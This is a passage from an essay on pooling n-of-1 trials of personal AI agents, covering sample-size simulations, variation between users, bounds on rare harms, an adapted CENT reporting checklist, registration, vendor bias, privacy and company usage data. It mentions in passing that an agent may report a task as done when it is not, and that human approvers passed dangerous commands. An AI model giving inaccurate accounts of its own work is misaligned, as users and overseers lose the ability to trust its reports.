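### The 2025 simulation

Pooled n-of-1 trials can need far fewer people than ordinary trials. Carrozzo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Two‐Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta‐Analysis of N‐of‐1 Studies*, simulated three ways of testing an app that reminds heart patients to exercise. In a parallel trial, each person either gets the app or doesn't. In a two-period crossover trial, each person spends one period with the app and one without. In the n-of-1 trials, each person goes through this pair of periods three times. The researchers looked for the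 number of people that gave an 80% chance of detecting the same small effect:

| Design | Periods per person | People needed | Total periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled n-of-1 trials | 6 | About 60 | 360 |
| Two-period crossover | 2 | About 300 | 600 |
| Parallel | 1 | About 600 to 840 | 600 to 840 |

When a tenth of the effect carried over into the next period, the pooled trials needed about 80 people.

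The advantage is much smaller when counted in total periods instead of people. Some of it comes from the analysis, which gave more weight to people whose results varied less, while the crossover analysis weighted everyone equally. Weighting by variability is risky for error rates, because a low recorded rate looks more precise than a high one. If one user had 1 error in 40 tasks and another had 4 in 40, the lower rate would get nearly four times the weight, and the average would be 4.1% instead of 6.25%. The binomial model avoids this bias.

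The simulation also assumed that the app had the same effect on every patient, although patients differed in how much they usually exercised. That effect was 0.15 on the simulation's scale. If individual effects had instead varied around an average of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting the average effect would have required about (2.8 × 0.5/0.15)² ≈ 87 people, even with perfect measurement of each one.

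Carrozzo and colleagues also tested a pool that grows one person at a time, with a significance test after each addition. With a strict correction for repeated testing, the pool needed 131 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. People would be tempted to test a public pool of agent trials repeatedly too, so its organisers should either fix the date of the analysis or use a method designed for repeated testing.

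According to *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects*, pooled trials typically cost more per patient than standard trials, although they often need fewer than 100 patients.

### How much do people differ?

The best available data on whether AI helps some people more than others come from METR's second trial with programmers, in which many participants held back tasks. TFD's March 2026 reanalysis found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the programmers expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. A partial-pooling model gave an average speedup of 7%, and 25% for the programmer with the highest estimate.

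These differences are uncertain. TFD didn't calculate any uncertainty, but METR (2026) gives an interval of 15% faster to 9% slower for the newly recruited programmers. Comparing two halves of a dataset roughly doubles the width of such an interval, so the one for the seven-point gap between 5% and 12% would probably span 40 points or more. TFD also explains that it tried several cut-offs and chose one hour partly because higher cut-offs produced larger differences.

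The 25% is the highest of many estimates, and the trial had only about 14 tasks per programmer, half of them with AI, so someone would have come out well ahead by luck alone. Partial pooling pulls extreme results towards the average, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The data can't rule out that AI helped everyone about equally.

They also can't rule out much larger differences, since the people and tasks most likely to benefit were often missing. TFD roughly adjusted for this by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest effects. That gave a speedup of 20%, which TFD presents as an illustration, not a best guess.

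### Pooling records of rare harms

Suppose 300 users each log 400 tasks and none records a serious harm. By the rule of three, the average rate of serious harm is probably below 1 in 40,000 tasks. With only one user's log, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 133.

The lower limit applies to the average user, and some users may face a much higher risk. If three of the 300 users have a set-up that causes a serious harm once in 1,000 tasks, there is still a 30% chance that the pooled records contain no serious harm. The records are also not fully independent, because one faulty update can affect every user on the same day. A clean record for 120,000 tasks on one version is therefore weaker evidence about the next version than 120,000 independent tasks would be.

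### What the studies have to share

Researchers can combine studies only if users define errors the same way and check for them equally carefully. Otherwise, differences in definitions or checking will look like differences between agents. If two agents both get 10% of tasks wrong, but one user notices 40% of the errors and the other notices 90%, the users will record error rates of 4% and 9%. Pooling their logs would then overstate the spread between users and understate the average error rate.

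Each study should therefore report the number of task opportunities and errors for each week and task category, using a common list of perhaps a dozen categories, such as payments, bookings and replies. Percentages alone aren't enough, because the statistical model also requires the number of tasks behind each rate. Studies should rate harms on a common severity scale. They should also record the AI model, the harness, the permissions and the date of every known change, and state who graded the outcomes, what share of tasks they checked and how they searched for silent omissions.

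Medical researchers have often failed to report this much. *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* (Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 108 n-of-1 trials, only 45% of which gave enough information for anyone to combine their results. In another review, of 100 reports, 79% didn't name a main outcome and 64% didn't state whether the treatment had caused any harm.

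CENT is a 25-item checklist meant to fix this. Here is a proposed version for personal agents:

| CENT item | What a user would report |
|---|---|
| 1. Title and abstract | "N-of-1 trial" and the agent's name in the title, so that others can find it |
| 2. Background and aims | The decision at stake, and why published error rates don't settle it |
| 3. Design | The number and length of periods, any practice month, any days left out, and later changes to the plan |
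| 4. Participant and setting | The user's experience with agents, language and connected accounts, and any ethics approval |
| 5. Treatments | The model, harness, permissions and standing instructions, and the tools the user has when working alone |
| 6. Outcomes | One main outcome, the written standards and the severity scale |
| 7. Sample size | The planned number of periods and tasks, and the harms that would end a period early |
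| 8. Random order | How the user chose the order, and the full planned sequence |
| 9. Concealment | How the user avoided knowing the next assignment while still able to move tasks |
| 10. Who assigned | The person or script that made the sequence and announced each turn |
| 11. Masking | Whether the grader knew who did each task |
| 12. Statistics | The test, and the allowance for carryover, trends and errors that cluster |
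| 13. Periods completed | The actual sequence, with reasons for every missed or altered week |
| 14. Dates | When the trial began and ended, and why it stopped |
| 15. Starting point | The user's own error rate and usual workload before the agent |
| 16. Numbers analysed | Periods and tasks included on each side, and tasks still pending or impossible to grade |
| 17. Results | Figures for every period, then the overall difference with its interval |
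| 18. Other analyses | Anything the user thought of after seeing the data, labelled as such |
| 19. Harms | Every harm on each side, or a statement that the user found none |
| 20. Limitations | Known gaps, such as an account that nobody checked |
| 21. Wider relevance | The kinds of user and task the result might apply to |
| 22. Interpretation | How the benefits compare with the harms, and whether the user kept the agent |
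| 23. Registration | Where and when the user registered the trial |
| 24. Protocol | Where to read the original plan |
| 25. Funding | Who paid, including free subscriptions and any role the vendor had |

A script could fill in much of this from the log. The outcomes, the random order and the statistics need the most thought, but the user has to settle those before starting anyway.

### Registering trials before they start

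A user whose agent saved ten hours a week is more likely to write about it than one who found no difference. Suppose an agent has no effect on time, and 100 users run trials of it. By chance, about half will see a saving and half a loss. If everyone with a saving publishes but only one in five of those with a loss does, 50 of the 60 published trials will show a saving. Partial pooling can't correct this, because the other 40 trials are missing from the data.

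Registration at least lets readers know that the missing trials exist. Before the first coin flip, the user would post a short plan with the main outcome, the number of periods and the expected end date. Readers could then count the trials that never reported and check whether the published ones had switched to a more favorable outcome. Medicine has a good rule on registration, but 97% of the n-of-1 trials in one review didn't state whether anyone had registered them, according to Shamseer and colleagues.

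Porcino and Vohra (2022), in *N-of-1 Trials, Their Reporting Guidelines, and the Advancement of Open Science Principles*, point out that most of what doctors learn from n-of-1 trials in ordinary care is lost. They propose a repository that accepts both these trials and research trials, and indexes them by condition and treatment. They also recommend SPENT, a companion to CENT for writing trial plans. A repository for agents could index trials by task category and agent, and send each user a one-click form on the planned end date, where even an answer such as "gave up in week three" would be useful.

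### Volunteers and vendors

People who will log their errands for twelve weeks probably differ from other users. They may write clearer instructions and catch more mistakes, but they may give the agent harder jobs. Suppose 80% of volunteers are programmers, whose agents make errors on 3% of tasks, while the other volunteers' agents make errors on 8%. The average error rate among volunteers is then 4%. If only 20% of all users are programmers, and the two groups' error rates stay the same, the average for all users is 7%.

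Researchers can correct for this by reweighting the groups, but only for differences they have recorded, and sign-up forms don't record traits like patience. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* adds that letting participants choose their own treatment limits what researchers can infer. If everyone picks their own agent and tasks, the pooled results show how well agents do the jobs people choose to give them, but not what would happen if an employer gave the same agent to all its staff.

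Vendors could recruit far more users than any volunteer project, and they know exactly which version each person has. But they also have an obvious interest in the result, and could pick experienced customers, leave out the week of a bad update, or count a task as done when the agent reports it as done. Wajo was unusually open about how it tested its own assistant, but it still wrote the tasks and judged the disputed cases.

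A vendor-run study would be more convincing if outsiders drew the sample of users, graded the outcomes and held the registered plan. The vendor should also commit to publishing the results whatever they are, and participants should get the same version of the agent as paying customers. Disclosing the vendor's role under CENT's funding item doesn't correct for a biased choice of users.

### Privacy and people who never agreed

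Pooling studies requires only counts and categories, so users don't have to share their emails or bank statements. But even counts can identify someone. A neighbour might recognise a user in a small town from an entry for a missed dialysis appointment on a known date. Shamseer and colleagues urge caution when a report combines details of the participant's condition, setting, dates and background. Porcino and Vohra suggest that for some trials, offering the data on request may be wiser than publishing everything.

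Researchers who pool agent studies could publish the month and the software version instead of the exact date, and merge categories that contain only one or two tasks. Because the exact date may be the only clue to an unannounced update, they could keep exact dates in a restricted copy.

Pooling can also affect whether a trial needs approval from an ethics board. Stunnenberg, Deinum and colleagues (2020), in *N-of-1 Trials*, developed a framework at a Dutch hospital for making that decision. They treat an n-of-1 trial as ordinary care if the drug is a justifiable choice for the patient, the trial adds no invasive or burdensome measurements, and doctors analyse only individual results. If researchers pool the results to learn about a group, the trial counts as research and needs approval before it starts. Ethics boards disagree about how to classify these trials. In a survey they cite of 59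 American boards, 43% regarded n-of-1 trials as research and 22% as care.

By analogy, someone who logs errands to decide whether to keep an agent needs no one's approval, but a project that pools a hundred such logs should go to an ethics board first. The analogy is loose because the framework assumes a doctor who is responsible for the patient and a patient who can consent. A trial of an agent also involves people who have only emailed the user. A friend may object to another company's model grading their messages, and shares the risk if the agent is randomly assigned to answer them.

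No established rule covers the other people who appear in the user's messages. A reasonable minimum would be to grade messages on the user's own device, share nothing that other people wrote, and ask permission from those who appear most often, such as a partner. The user should also exclude from random assignment tasks where a mistake would mainly hurt someone else, such as replying to a bereaved friend. The report should include the number of tasks excluded for this reason, because otherwise the agent will appear to have handled the whole inbox.

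### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies already have records from far more users than any volunteer study could attract. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks. A company whose agents handle a million tasks a day would see about ten cases daily, while a user with ten tasks a day would wait 27 years on average for one. The company can also compare versions within hours of an update, and its data include people who would never keep a log.

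But these records mostly stop when the conversation ends. In Anthropic's 2026 data, Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests for single actions. That is weak evidence that the actions were right, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. Even a correct action may not have the intended result.

The gap is wider for a household because the company can't tell from the chat that a refund never arrived or that a friend waited at the wrong restaurant. It also can't see how often the user paid bills late before using the agent.

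Small studies that check real outcomes could help correct estimates from the large dataset. Suppose a company's automatic check of transcripts flags 2% of all tasks as failures. Among 500 users who let researchers compare the agent's work with their bank statements and sent mail, the same check flags 1.5% of tasks, but the researchers find errors in 4.5%. Adding this three-point gap to the company's figure gives about 5% for all users. That estimate is right only if the check misses failures in the same share of tasks for everyone else as for the volunteers.
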